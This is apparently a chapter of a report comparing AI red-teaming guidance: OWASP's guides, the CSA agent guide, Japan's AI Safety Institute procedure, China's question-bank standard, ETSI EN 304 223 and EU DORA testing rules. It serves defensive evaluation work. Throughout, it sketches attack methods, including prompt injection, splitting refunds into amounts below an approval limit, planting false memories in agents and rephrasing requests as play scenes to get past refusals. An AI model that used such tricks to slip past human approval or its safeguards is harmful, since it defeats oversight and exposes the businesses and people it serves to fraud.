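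Sellers can read the criteria too, so within a few months every brochure may promise human verification and custom attacks. A buyer can test the claim of human verification by asking for a finding that the human check overturned, since any firm that really checks its findings will have several.

usd found the criteria solid but too general in places. It argued that even a "simple" chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions, so the division into simple and advanced systems can hide the real risk. The shoe shop's agent looks like a customer-service chatbot, but it pays out money. usd also thought the criteria gave automated tools too much prominence and neglected the websites, apps and databases around the AI. It prefers scenario-based analysis to "mere checklists". usd sells testing by experienced people, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its example of the chatbot is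 a good one. It also notes that people in German-speaking markets would call most of these services penetration tests, which means that a German buyer may not realise the criteria are relevant.

### Reporting what nobody tested

The *AI Exchange*, a separate OWASP project, provides 384 pages of free guidance on AI security. It combines an open community with a group of selected experts and a partnership with formal standards bodies. OWASP credits it with shaping ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on AI security, and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act. Text written by volunteers can therefore end up in a formal standard after people have already used it for years.

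The Exchange's most useful contribution to red-teaming is its rule that teams report what they did not test. In its advice on agents, OWASP's *AI security testing* tells teams to define the minimum coverage before they start. They should record which layers they tested, how deeply and with how many attacks, and report every threat category they did not test, because "coverage gaps are findings". Similarly, for systems that retrieve documents, the team must report any untested route through which documents can enter as a finding and may not assume it is safe.

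An ordinary report lists flaws, and readers tend to assume that anything not listed is fine. Under the Exchange's rule, the shoe shop's team would have to report "we did not test uploaded photographs" as a finding alongside the refund flaw. The shop's manager would then have to accept the risk or pay for another two days of testing. An assessor can check compliance by comparing the list of threats with the log, without judging how imaginative the testers were. Recording a gap as a finding goes further than leaving a blank in a report template, such as those planned in the ISO/IEC scope, because somebody has to respond to a finding.

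The rule can only expose gaps in a list that somebody has made, so it would still miss the shoe shop's forgotten product reviews. OWASP makes such an omission less likely by telling teams to begin by listing every agent, tool, data source and route for outside text, including messages between agents. The rule also puts candid providers at a commercial disadvantage, since one that admits to five gaps looks worse than one that admits to none, even if it did more work. Buyers could prevent this by giving all providers the same list of threats, so that any category a provider left out would be obvious.

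The rest of the testing guidance combines routine and skilled work. To test for prompt injection, where an attacker slips instructions into text that a model reads, the team starts with a standard collection of attacks and tailors them to the system. OWASP calls this tailoring "a creative process" and gives the example of getting a car dealer's chatbot to quote a price. The team then automates the attacks, varies their wording and runs them several times. For agents, OWASP wants findings to include how often an attack worked, not only a pass or fail. It also warns against dismissing a rare result when the harm would be severe.

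### The Cloud Security Alliance's guide to agents

The Exchange refers teams that test agents to a separate guide for their main method. It produced that guide with the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association. *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, a set of notes on the guide, names the CSA's AI Organizational Responsibilities Working Group as the guide's publisher. OWASP's own guide of January 2025 had already listed twelve tasks from a draft of the CSA guide.

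Several of the twelve, such as attacks on suppliers or computing resources, would also apply to ordinary software. Others make sense only when an AI system acts on its own over time. One is the "checker-out-of-the-loop" vulnerability, where the person meant to supervise an agent doesn't get the chance. If the shoe shop required staff to approve refunds above €100, a tester might get the agent to pay €300 in three instalments of €100. Testers also try to corrupt an agent's memory. A tester could tell the agent on Monday that she has a special returns agreement, then come back on Thursday to see whether it applies the agreement. Testers also trace the "blast radius", or how far the damage spreads. A false refund might also make a warehouse agent send out a new pair of shoes.

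Another task, on untraceability, is to check whether anyone can reconstruct what an agent did and why. A red team can find a problem here without a successful attack. For example, a shop's payment log might show a refund while nothing shows which message caused it, which would leave the shop no way to investigate a real fraud.

OWASP advises teams to add some tests specific to agents. They should pursue one goal across several sessions, because a safeguard that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth. They should check whether a large number of approval requests makes the human reviewer less careful. They should also send forged requests directly to the payment service, bypassing the agent, because a €100 limit that exists only in the agent's instructions will not stop an attacker who gets the agent to ignore it. This last test is easy to script, but a team that only chats with the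 agent would not run it.

### The 2026 manual

OWASP described its 2025 guide as an introductory primer and promised more detailed papers. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, published on 20 October 2026, sets out eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation.

Unlike the guide's four phases, which are places to look, the manual's eight are steps in an attack. This makes the manual somewhat harder to use as a checklist, because the team can't plan the fifth step until it knows what the fourth achieved. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the draft that was open for comment in July. During reconnaissance, testers might infer which model a product uses from the way it refuses requests. In the persistence phase, they try to make an attack outlast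 the conversation by corrupting an agent's memory or tools. After the exercise, the team turns each successful attack into a test that runs again whenever the product changes, and gives the defenders a way to detect the attack.

NeuralTrust also lists the draft's metrics, which include attack success rate, pass@k and recall. In this setting, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which reflects an attacker's position better than the success rate for a single try. The shop's gift-message attack, which succeeds 20% of the time, would work at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time. Recall is the share of real cases that a test picks up. A team can calculate it for a set of already labelled examples, but not for a whole product, because the total number of flaws is unknown.

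### Checklist work and the part of vendors

Some of OWASP's advice encourages checklist work. In an appendix on metrics, OWASP suggests that a red team show its value to the company with figures such as tests completed each week and total tokens (pieces of text) processed. The easiest way to raise both figures is to run more stock prompts. Elsewhere in the guide, OWASP proposes counting the vulnerabilities found. It adds that the real measure is whether the exercise properly tested the chosen uses and attack scenarios, but managers who want a chart for the board will probably prefer the counts.

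There is little evidence of how organisations use OWASP's documents. OWASP (2026) reports that the project has more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn, and that the 2026 edition of its best-known list, the Top 10 risks for applications built on language models, was downloaded more than 10,000 times in 48 hours, but those figures only measure interest. HiddenLayer, a security vendor, recommends using the Top 10 to decide what to test and the guide's phases to decide how, then adding further considerations. This is a reasonable way to begin, because OWASP checked the latest ranking against thousands of real incidents, but a team that tests only for those ten risks will miss any that are specific to its own product. No study seems to have compared teams that follow OWASP's guide with teams that don't.

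The choice of tools can narrow a test in the same way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the analogy of a red team testing a bank. Lockpicks help the team test the doors but look suspicious if it is trying to talk its way past the staff. If the tools don't match the bank's real worries, the test may give the bank a false sense of security. A company makes the same mistake if it buys a scanner and then ticks the checklist items the scanner covers.

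The people who write these documents often work for firms that sell testing. The guide names more than 100 supporting organisations, including customers such as FedEx. The list also includes Dreadnode, which Agent Security Index lists as a commercial red-teaming provider, and Microsoft, whose free tool PyRIT the guide calls "excellent". NeuralTrust's jailbreak technique appears in the appendix to the 2026 manual. Modalavalasa (2026) reports in *Three Landscapes, One Security Shift* that OWASP published its first survey of dedicated red-teaming products in April 2026, two months after the criteria for judging them.

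OWASP responds that the project is neutral between vendors and that sponsors get recognition but no special say in how it is run. The free licence also removes one of the grievances of 2014. But vendors can influence a document without controlling it. The criteria favour providers whose tests fit into a customer's software pipeline and can replay attacks from logs. These features are useful, but a company with a platform can offer them more easily than a very good tester working alone.

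The volunteers foresaw part of the checklist problem. In a comment on the 2024 proposal, John Sotiropoulos, who led the project's work on aligning standards, wrote that few people used mappings between frameworks except those compiling compliance documents or vendor reports. He wanted a guide to how the standards fit together. Two years later OWASP still published the crosswalk to 25 frameworks, presumably because compliance departments make up much of its readership.

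OWASP calls its checklists "a concise list of techniques rather than fully fleshed-out methodologies" and expects organisations to select and adapt what is relevant. It also asks that experts review subtle results and that people keep making the decisions. OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) gives some support for involving experts, since AI reduced the expertise needed to attack live targets in its trials but did not eliminate it.

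This is a fair answer for an experienced team, which can pick the thirty tasks that matter for a refund agent and ignore the rest. But OWASP also wrote the guide for newcomers, and told them the list might be enough for many organisations. Newcomers lack the skill to select and adapt tasks, so they are likely to choose the ones they already know how to do. If they also followed the AI Exchange's rule, they would at least have to tell their manager which threats they had left out.

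## National guidance in Japan and China

Japan and China have both issued national documents on testing generative AI. The Japan AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024, published a procedure for red teams, while China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, drew up a list of risks, a minimum number of test questions and a pass mark. A company can complete the Japanese procedure without learning whether its product is safe enough to sell, or reach the Chinese pass mark without anyone having seriously tried to break the product.

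### Japan's 15 steps

The Japan AI Safety Institute first published its red-teaming guide in September 2024 as *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2024). The newest edition, version 1.10, is the *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025). It covers systems built on large language models and is mainly for the managers who develop or provide them and the executives above those managers.

| Step | What happens | Who leads |
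|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide to hold an exercise and form the red team | System's manager or security department, with executives' approval |
| 2 | Find money, staff and tools, and hire outsiders if necessary | System's manager |
| 3 | Study the system and write the plan | Red team |
| 4 | Prepare accounts, logs and a place to test | Red team |
| 5 | Agree whom to alert if something goes wrong | Red team |
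| 6 | Write risk scenarios | Attack planner, with experts and managers |
| 7 | Write attack scenarios | Attack planner |
| 8 | Attack | Attack planner |
| 9 | Keep records | Red team |
| 10 | Close temporary accounts and restore defences | Attack planner, with system's manager |
| 11 | Analyse the results | Attack planner |
| 12 | Write the results report and check its facts | Attack planner |
| 13 | Write the final report | System's manager |
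| 14 | Plan and make improvements | System's manager |
| 15 | Check the improvements and attack again if necessary | System's manager |

Nearly all of the guidance is advisory. It sets no pass threshold, and the institute expects organisations to adapt the steps to their own structure.

The red team needs at least an attack planner and experts on the system or its field. The planner, who usually also carries out the attacks, should know attack methods, real incidents and defences, and have the technical skill to use that knowledge. For a medical chatbot, the experts might be doctors, pharmacists, nurses or lawyers who know health law. Like NIST, the institute asks for a high level of expertise without defining that level. But it also asks that the planner be independent of the system's manager, which an assessor can check on an organisation chart.

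The first exercise should normally take place before release, and the institute advises red teams to start analysing risks while the system is still being planned. This partly provides the early questioning that Majumdar and colleagues found missing from AI red-teaming. After release, the company should test again periodically and whenever something important changes, such as the model, its defences or the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model). Later exercises can focus on one component or concern at a time.

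### One risk, from system diagram to attack

The guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute separates risk scenarios from attack scenarios. Each attack scenario should state where the team will attack, how it will get in and which techniques it will combine. The guide's most detailed example is a system in which a language model writes operating-system commands and other software runs them.

In step 6, the team diagrams the system and traces how information moves between the model, the application around it, its plug-ins, and the internal and outside sources it uses. It also lists what it needs to protect, such as personal information and company know-how. The attack planner then notes that a malicious prompt could make the model write a harmful command. Data scientists and IT staff assess how feasible this is and how far the damage would spread. In the example, an attacker could shut down or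 destroy the whole system. Managers and the risk department identify the business consequences as lost sales, a damaged reputation, a falling share price and shareholder lawsuits.

At this point the team has a risk scenario but no attack. In step 7, the planner sorts the components by origin, because a component's origin limits how the team can test it. The team can usually test a commercial model only by sending inputs and studying the outputs (black-box testing), but it can also examine the internals of a model the company built itself. In the example, the team tests the application in its development environment and reaches the model through the supplier's interface. It leaves out the training data, which the supplier may not disclose. An attack could enter through the user's input, internal documents, outside sources or a commercial database.

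The attack scenario then has three parts. The tester must get a malicious prompt past the checks on input, make the model write a command its developers did not expect, and get that command past the checks on output so that the system runs it. If the last part fails, the report can show that the model wrote the command but the system blocked it. This layout lets a team test both the model and the system in one exercise, a choice the ISO/IEC drafters had left open.

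The separation also lets people work within their expertise. A risk manager knows how much harm a day without the system would do and doesn't need to know how to write a malicious prompt.

In Step 8, the team first runs a large collection of known prompts against the model to see which kinds work. It then rewrites the successful ones to fit the attack scenario and attacks the whole system. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that automated tools report many false successes, so experts have to check them by hand. It also describes the prepared attacks as "only a starting point". If a tester notices a new weakness, the team should change the scenario or add another. So the shoe shop tester who left her plan after noticing the repeated gift message would be following the procedure.

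The institute also advises teams to decide beforehand what counts as a success and how many times to repeat an attack, but it doesn't suggest a number.

### A trial on a company chatbot

The Japan AI Safety Institute tried its red-teaming procedure on a chatbot that searches a company's internal documents, and added what it learned to version 1.10 of its guide. The institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Detailed Explanation Document* (2025) lists seven risk scenarios from the trial, including a malicious prompt that extracts confidential information, false data planted among the documents, and a flood of requests that stops the service.

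To choose which scenarios to test, the team rates the feasibility and impact of each as high (3 points), medium (2) or low (1) and adds the two scores. A total of 5 or 6 is high risk, 3 or 4 is medium, and 2 is low. The method is simple enough for a newcomer to use, but the ratings depend on judgement.

In one of the seven scenarios, an employee uses the chatbot to read documents she isn't allowed to open. The trial team rated the impact high but the feasibility low, because the test environment didn't manage access rights. The team put the overall risk at medium to low and left the scenario out of the exercise. On the institute's own scale, however, high impact (3 points) plus low feasibility (1 point) makes a medium risk, and a note on the table says to test anything rated medium or above. The institute offers the scale only as an example, so the team broke no rule, but a company that copied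 the table would not test for something its own staff might well try in the first week.

The trial also shows how much discretion the procedure gives teams over coverage. According to the main guide, the risk scenarios must address seven aspects of AI safety, including toxic output, privacy and fairness. The trial team decided that fairness and high-risk or unintended use mattered little for this chatbot, and greyed out both columns. That may be right for a tool that looks up office documents, and one of the scenarios does mention discriminatory remarks. Another team could have decided differently and still followed the guide.

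### Two reports and a dissolved team

The institute advises teams to have automated tools save every log they can. When people attack by hand, the team can route their prompts through a proxy, a relay that records everything passing through it, so nobody has to stop and take notes. This would have helped the students in the software-testing experiments who complained that keeping a log interrupted their work. After a repair, the team uses the records to repeat the attack.

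The attack planner's results report covers the dates, preconditions, routes into the system and scenarios. For each successful attack, it gives the exact prompt and response, why it counted as a success, the likely harm and whether the system's operators noticed. A shop that detects a fraudulent refund within a minute is much better off than one that finds out at the end of the quarter, even if the same prompt worked on both.

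A team that decides not to carry out a high-risk attack for legal, ethical or social reasons should still include the scenario in its report. OWASP's AI Exchange goes further by asking teams to report every threat category they did not test.

The system's manager then writes the final report, which adds the effect on the business and proposes improvements. The manager knows the business best but may also have a release date to meet. Executives may see only this final report, so it would help them to ask for the results report too.

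The institute advises dissolving the red team once executives approve the improvement plan in step 14, but checking the repairs and, if necessary, attacking again don't happen until step 15. By then, the people best able to get around a repair may have moved on to other work.

The institute acknowledges that real attackers may succeed even when every red-team attack fails, because red teams have limited time and money.

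### China's question banks

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is a technical document that became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and it took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters came from universities, state bodies and companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

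*Cybersecurity technology* (2025), a standards seller's listing, classes the standard as "recommended", but it probably carries more weight than that label suggests. According to its introduction, the standard supports the filing and registration of AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so a company that needs to register such a service has a strong reason to follow it.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, and its appendix sets a minimum number of test questions for each.

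| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copying protected work, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy | 20 |
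| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Medical or financial answers that are badly wrong or useless | 20 |

The whole bank must contain at least 2,000 questions. The minimums for the separate risks add up to 1,130, leaving the other 870 to be distributed freely. The questions must cover every language the service supports and every kind of output, such as text or images. The bank must be updated at least once a month.

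To assess a model, people judge its answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank. They also use keyword lists and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to check its answers to another random sample of at least 1,000 questions. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

A model could pass that test by refusing to answer anything, so there are two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, religion, gender and health. The assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. NIST guarded against the same problem in its ARIA pilot by counting unnecessary refusals as failures.

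The main text requires a 90% pass rate, using the word "shall". The question banks, sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". A provider might therefore argue for measuring the pass rate differently, though it would have to persuade its assessor.

This is scripted testing, because the questions and the criteria for judging the answers are written beforehand. It fits NIST's narrow definition of testing much better than red-teaming does. Writing a safety risk question bank may take some of a red-teamer's skill, since the drafters define it as a set of questions that can make the model produce risky output.

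The standard requires providers to monitor what users type in order to prevent deliberate attacks such as prompt injection. But under the appendix, the assessor checks this by reading the provider's documents and logs, and doesn't have to try an injection. China may cover red-teaming proper in another document, but the two companion standards that the drafters recommend cover data labelling and the safety of training data.

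### What a 90% pass rate tells a regulator

Suppose a bank has 2,000 questions and a model gives acceptable answers to 900 of the 1,000 drawn. With 95% confidence, it would answer between about 88.7% and 91.3% of the whole bank acceptably, assuming that it would answer each question the same way again. A model that would fail a fifth of the bank has practically no chance of passing, so the test is good at keeping plainly bad models off the market. It also takes fairly little work. People have to judge 1,000 answers in the main test and 600 in the refusal tests, which would take about 53 hours at two minutes each.

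The average doesn't show where the failures are. Only 50 of the bank's 2,000 questions need to cover promoting terrorism or extremism, so a model that failed all 50 and answered everything else well would score about 97.5%. The refusal test probably wouldn't catch it either. Its bank needs only 20 questions on the subject out of 500, so a model that answered all 20 and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 96% and pass in about 19 draws out of 20.

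A separate pass mark for each risk would expose such a model, but it would need more questions. A model that fails one request in ten has about a 12% chance of answering 20 questions without a failure.

The score also doesn't measure how a model handles questions unlike those in the bank. A model might answer 950 of the 1,000 questions acceptably, then fail 600 of them when they are rewritten as scenes from a play. The original score would still be correct, because the bank contained no plays. The margin of error of a point or two accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn from the bank. Drawing more questions wouldn't correct for what the bank leaves out.

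A regulator can't tell how much harm a 90% pass rate implies without knowing how people use the service. If a service answers a million questions a day and one in a thousand resembles those in the bank, a model at the pass mark would give about 100 unacceptable answers a day, or one in 10,000. If users asked such questions ten times as often, it would give about 1,000.

The Chinese drafters define model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing. Users may see fewer bad answers than the score suggests, because a filter could remove many of the failures. This probably makes a 10% failure rate easier to accept, but it means that the score describes the model and not the service people use. The Japanese institute instead advises testing the whole AI system, because a secure model doesn't guarantee a secure system.

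### Whether fixed questions make results comparable

The Chinese standard sets the number and subjects of the test questions but doesn't supply the questions. Two companies that write their own question banks may both report 93% even if one test was much harder than the other. A regulator or outside assessor can compare the two models properly only by asking both the same questions.

The standard suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is sensible during development, but if a provider trains its model on questions that later appear in the assessment, the higher score will partly measure what the model has memorised. The monthly update makes this overlap less likely, although the appendix doesn't specify how many questions must change. New questions also make it harder to compare a model's scores over time, since a fall from 93%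 in March to 91% in June might only mean that the June questions were harder.

Even so, the Chinese approach is much easier to enforce. An official can reject a model that gets 899 acceptable answers out of 1,000. The company can dispute individual answers, especially in vague categories such as harming the "national image", but both sides know what they are arguing about. A pass mark also enforces whatever is on the list, including, in this case, restrictions on what would be ordinary political speech in many countries.

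Under the Japanese procedure, an official could show that a company had skipped a step, but would struggle to show that it had done a step badly. Comparing companies would also be hard, because each writes its own scenarios and decides how often to try an attack. If attacks succeeded in two of seven scenarios at one company and one of three at another, the official couldn't tell which system was weaker.

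The Japanese procedure is better suited to unusual products. If a shoe shop lets its chatbot issue refunds, steps 6 and 7 lead the team to examine the payment service. The 31 risks in the Chinese guidance mostly concern what a model writes and don't include paying the wrong person, so the shop could pass with an excellent score and still lose money through mistaken refunds.

A regulator can use both a question bank and red teaming. Step 8 of the Japanese procedure already starts with a stock of prepared attacks, which is effectively a question bank. A red team would still have to find new attacks, and the successful ones would be a good source of the new questions that Chinese providers need every month. If the play-script attack worked this month, it could go into next month's bank, and an assessor could then try it on every model.

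### Use so far

There is little evidence of how either document has changed practice. The chatbot trial shows that a team can carry out the Japanese procedure, but it didn't compare the results with those of an experienced team working without the guide.

The institute has since put more effort into tools. In September 2025, the Japan AI Safety Institute released open-source software for evaluating AI safety, and the following month it formed a task force with several companies to improve it. The task force's report (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026) also mentions a working group that is developing evaluation frameworks for particular industries. *マルチターン自動レッドチーミングとAISI国際ネットワーク* (Semitsu, 2025) describes the institute's work with partners on automated red-teaming over several turns of conversation. The procedure alone can't ensure that different companies run the same tests, but ready-made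 tools would make that easier.

The red-teaming guide dates from March 2025 and is starting to become outdated. In July 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute revised the companion guide on what to evaluate, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), because more companies were using AI agents. The red-teaming guide has an example of a model that writes commands for other software to run, which is close to an agent, but its scenarios don't cover an agent working through a long task.

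CSET, which translated *Cybersecurity Technology*, considers it unclear how far Chinese authorities can enforce the stricter measures when the country's AI companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. The standard requires providers to have a system for repeating their safety assessment after every important update. For a company that updates its model every two weeks, 53 hours of reading answers would take one person most of the working time between releases.

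## Who may act as the red team

NIST, OWASP and the Japan AI Safety Institute all ask for a skilled red team without specifying how skilled it must be. An assessor can't check whether a team meets that request, and a customer can't usefully put it in a contract. A new European standard on AI security covers the team's qualifications in one sentence, while the European rules for test attacks on a bank's computers specify years of experience, references and insurance.

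### One sentence in a European standard

*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (EN 304 223) sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted it in December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

Under the ninth of the ETSI standard's 13 principles, developers must ensure that the models and systems they release "have been tested as part of a security assessment process". A company that puts an AI system to use, which ETSI calls a system operator, "shall conduct testing prior to the system being deployed with support from Developers". For security testing, both "should use independent security testers with technical skills relevant to their AI systems". The standard doesn't use the term "red team".

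The shoe shop with the refund agent is a system operator, so it must test the agent before launch. The shop could claim to have met that requirement if the programmer who set up the agent typed ten prompts into it one afternoon. ETSI only recommends independent testers with relevant skills. It doesn't define "independent" or "relevant", so a shop that followed the recommendation would have to decide what they mean. A colleague from accounts might count as independent, and a web developer who has used a few chatbots might have relevant skills.

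In a talk on radio equipment, ETSI (2021) warned that security testing is hard to map onto "legally certain requirements", and distinguished objective tests from those that involve some human judgement. A different committee produced EN 304 223, but anyone who tried to make "technical skills relevant to their AI systems" a mandatory ("shall") requirement would face the same difficulty.

Companies that sell testing have described some of the standard's recommendations as requirements. Intertek's *ETSI establish a baseline cybersecurity standard for AI* calls the sentence on independent testers a "notable requirement", although it is only a recommendation. Woolslayer (2026), in *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, writes for HackerOne, which sells AI red-teaming. He correctly says that ETSI encourages independent testers, but he also says it requires organisations to treat major updates as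 new releases, which is also only a recommendation. Woolslayer expects the standard to influence audits and purchasing. If buyers learn about it from summaries like these, some will probably demand what ETSI only recommends.

### Attacking a bank under EU law

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires important financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which a red team attacks a firm's live systems as real attackers might. The detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which closely follows TIBER-EU, a European framework for intelligence-based red-teaming in finance. The rules concern ordinary computer systems, but they show what a binding text on red teams looks like.

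The European Commission limits tests on live systems to firms where the risk is justified, because such tests can go wrong. These firms include systemically important banks, payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, clearing houses, and the largest trading venues and insurers. The responsible authority can exempt firms on this list or add others.

A small control team inside the bank manages the exercise. The bank's defenders, called the blue team, don't know about it, since knowing would make them more alert than usual. An outside company gathers intelligence on who might attack the bank and how. The testers then carry out the attack. Test managers from the authority follow each phase and approve the main documents.

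| Phase | What the rules fix | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Outline plan within 3 months of the authority's notice, scope within 6 | Which critical functions to test, and the "flags" (objectives) that testers try to reach |
| Threat intelligence | At least three scenarios, which between them cover loss of service, altered data and leaked data | Which attackers to imitate and what they would want |
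| Attack | At least 12 weeks, with a progress report every week | How to get in and where to go next |
| Closure | Red team's report within 4 weeks, defenders' report and a joint replay of the attack within 10 | Which other attacks to explore together |
| Repair | A repair plan within 8 weeks of the authority confirming that both reports are complete | What to fix, in what order and by when |

Suppose the intelligence company learns that a criminal group has been sending false job applications to people who work in payments. In one scenario, the group could be trying to alter payment instructions, and the flag could be access to the payment system. The testers would email a false application of their own. If nobody opened it for a month, the control team could give the testers a "leg-up", such as an employee's login, so that they could continue. The bank would learn that the email had failed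 and how far an intruder with a login could get.

AI red teams could use this method too. If a filter blocks every attack on a chatbot, the developer could switch it off halfway through the exercise so that the team can test the model behind it. The report would have to disclose this help, as the European Commission requires for banks, or readers would think the team had beaten the filter.

At most one of the chosen scenarios may use an imagined threat instead of a known one. That makes sense for banks, which criminals have been attacking for decades. A new kind of AI agent has no such history, so the limit could prevent the red team from testing the most likely attacks.

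### Room to improvise

Before the attack begins, the testers write a plan that describes each expected route into the bank and lists the techniques they may and may not use. The leader of the control team and the test managers must approve any later change to the plan, including a change of target. A tester who noticed something odd, as the shoe shop's tester did with the gift message, could try it if it fell within the plan, but would need permission before moving to a system outside the plan.

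Waiting for permission slows the team down, but a careless step in a live payment system could stop people's wages. An AI red team that works on a copy of the system has much less reason to wait. If an AI standard applied the same approval rule to tests on copies, it would delay testing and add little safety.

The red team's final report lists the flags it reached and missed, the routes that worked and failed, any departures from the plan and any leg-ups, and analyses the causes of each successful attack. The bank must explain in its scope document why any critical function was left out of the test. These requirements resemble the OWASP AI Exchange's rule that teams report what they did not test, but here an authority reads the documents.

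At the end of the test, the authority issues an attestation that gives the dates, the functions in scope, the number of days of active attack and whether the bank used its own staff as testers. The attestation doesn't have to include whether the bank withstood the attack, and there is no pass mark, so a bank can hire the best attackers it can find without risking the attestation.

### Five years and five references

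Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 27* reproduces the law behind these rules. Its first requirement, that testers be "of the highest suitability and reputability", is as vague as ETSI's. Testers must also have specific expertise in red-teaming, and either hold certification from an accreditation body or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework.

The European Commission sets more specific requirements. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red-teaming, and at least two other testers with two years each. Between them, they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. Their company must provide five references, detailed CVs, copies of certificates and proof of insurance. The requirements for the intelligence company are similar but slightly lower, with three references instead of five.

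An official could check most of this in an afternoon. However, the rules count years of penetration testing and red-teaming together, so someone who has run much the same penetration test every week for two years meets the minimum. The Commission itself warns that a conventional penetration test often examines a single system in isolation and that banks need people who can do more. References help to exclude incompetent firms, but a customer may be very pleased with a red team that found nothing.

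The rules are less exact about skills. The red team must show an "appropriate level" of knowledge in areas that include the bank's business, writing software exploits, getting into buildings and deceiving staff. The bank's control team judges whether it does, and the authority can object to the control team's choice.

In exceptional circumstances, such as when no qualified firm is available, a bank may hire people who don't meet all the criteria if it takes steps to reduce the added risk and records those steps. The attestation was apparently meant to disclose this, but the published regulation refers to a paragraph of Article 5 that doesn't exist.

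Under DORA, banks that EU supervisors class as significant may use only external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority agrees. The internal team must have a leader and at least two others, all of whom have worked for the firm or its group's IT company for the past 12 months. The firm needs a written policy on their competence, training and conflicts of interest, and must use external testers for every third test. A team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal. The threat intelligence must always come from outside.

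The arrangement for these other firms might suit AI developers. A developer's own staff know a model's history and can start attacking it long before an outsider could sign a contract, but they have colleagues who want to release it. Under a similar rule, staff could do two tests out of three, and an outside team would do the third and look for what they had missed.

### What penetration testers wanted from a standard

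In *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (2016), Knowles, Baron and McGarr asked whether penetration testing needed formal standards. They interviewed 54 people, mostly in the United Kingdom: 32 from firms that sold tests, 15 clients and 9 from bodies that coordinate or regulate the work, with two people belonging to two groups. McGarr worked for BSI, a standards publisher that was a partner in the research.

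The interviewees strongly opposed a new standard for individual testers. They thought that techniques changed too fast for a standard to keep up and that existing British qualifications worked well. Many did want an independent professional body like those in medicine or law, which can take away a person's right to practise. But most of this support came from managers. Testers feared that somebody might later use such a body to control who could do security research.

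Clients had trouble before testing began, and one said that "you need to be an expert yourself to buy an expert". Sellers disagreed on whether a penetration test includes exploiting the flaws it finds, and some didn't exploit them by default. Lancaster University's *Ethical hacking industry needs greater professional standards report highlight* describes the frustration of firms whose competitors sold vulnerability assessments as penetration tests. OWASP's criteria are meant to prevent a similar problem in AI, where a buyer gets a list of stock jailbreaks instead of a red team. In the interviews, 18 sellers and 5 clients supported agreed definitions of the services, although the researchers didn't ask everyone.

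Enthusiasm for a standard method was low. No firm followed a single published methodology, and one described its own as "a combination of everybody's". Knowles and colleagues concluded that standards could help at the start and end of an engagement, but not with the attack itself. This conclusion partly reflects the study's design, because they knew that testers disliked technical standards and chose to concentrate on other parts of the work. The study offers stronger evidence that buyers were confused than that a standard for the attack would have failed.

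Clients could also undermine a test without breaking any rule. Some public bodies needed a penetration test to join a government network, and several clients said that others in their position deliberately narrowed the scope so that the testers would find less. They blamed this on the scheme, which they said punished bad results. Even skilled testers can't find flaws in systems outside the scope. The EU's rules for banks reduce this problem by having the authority approve the scope. A standard for AI red-teaming would need a similar check wherever a bad report can block a product's release.

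### What an examination can show

A personal certificate is meant to save buyers from having to judge a tester's skill themselves. At the time of the interviews, CREST, a British industry body, offered three levels of qualification for penetration testers, which required an estimated 2,500, 6,000 and 10,000 hours of experience. Ten thousand hours is five or six years of full-time work, close to what the EU now requires of a red team's manager. Above these three levels, CREST had separate qualifications for managers and technical specialists in intelligence-led red-teaming.

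Certificates vary in what they examine. According to Knowles and colleagues, the Certified Ethical Hacker qualification used only multiple-choice questions at the time, yet job advertisements often asked for it. Candidates for the Offensive Security Certified Professional had to break into systems in a virtual laboratory, and employers increasingly valued it for that reason. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, by Knowles, Such and colleagues, analysed 74 cyber security qualifications and found five techniques for assessing competence. A rule that requires only "a recognised certificate" could therefore admit people who have never attacked a system.

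*Technical Competence Requirements* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes competence as the knowledge and skills that people need for security evaluations, such as familiarity with common industry practices and terminology. An examiner can test knowledge of terms fairly easily. It would be much harder to write a question that identifies testers who will wonder about odd behavior, such as an agent repeating a gift message.

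For AI red-teaming, a laboratory examination would show more than a written one. The examiners could give each candidate a copy of the shoe shop's agent and a day to get a refund it shouldn't give. They would have to replace the exercise often, because an attack that works on one model may fail on the next, and allow for luck, because a good attack can fail several times in a row. Even then, candidates would know there was something to find, so the examination would not test how well they decide whether to keep going on the third day of finding nothing, as they may have to on a real project.

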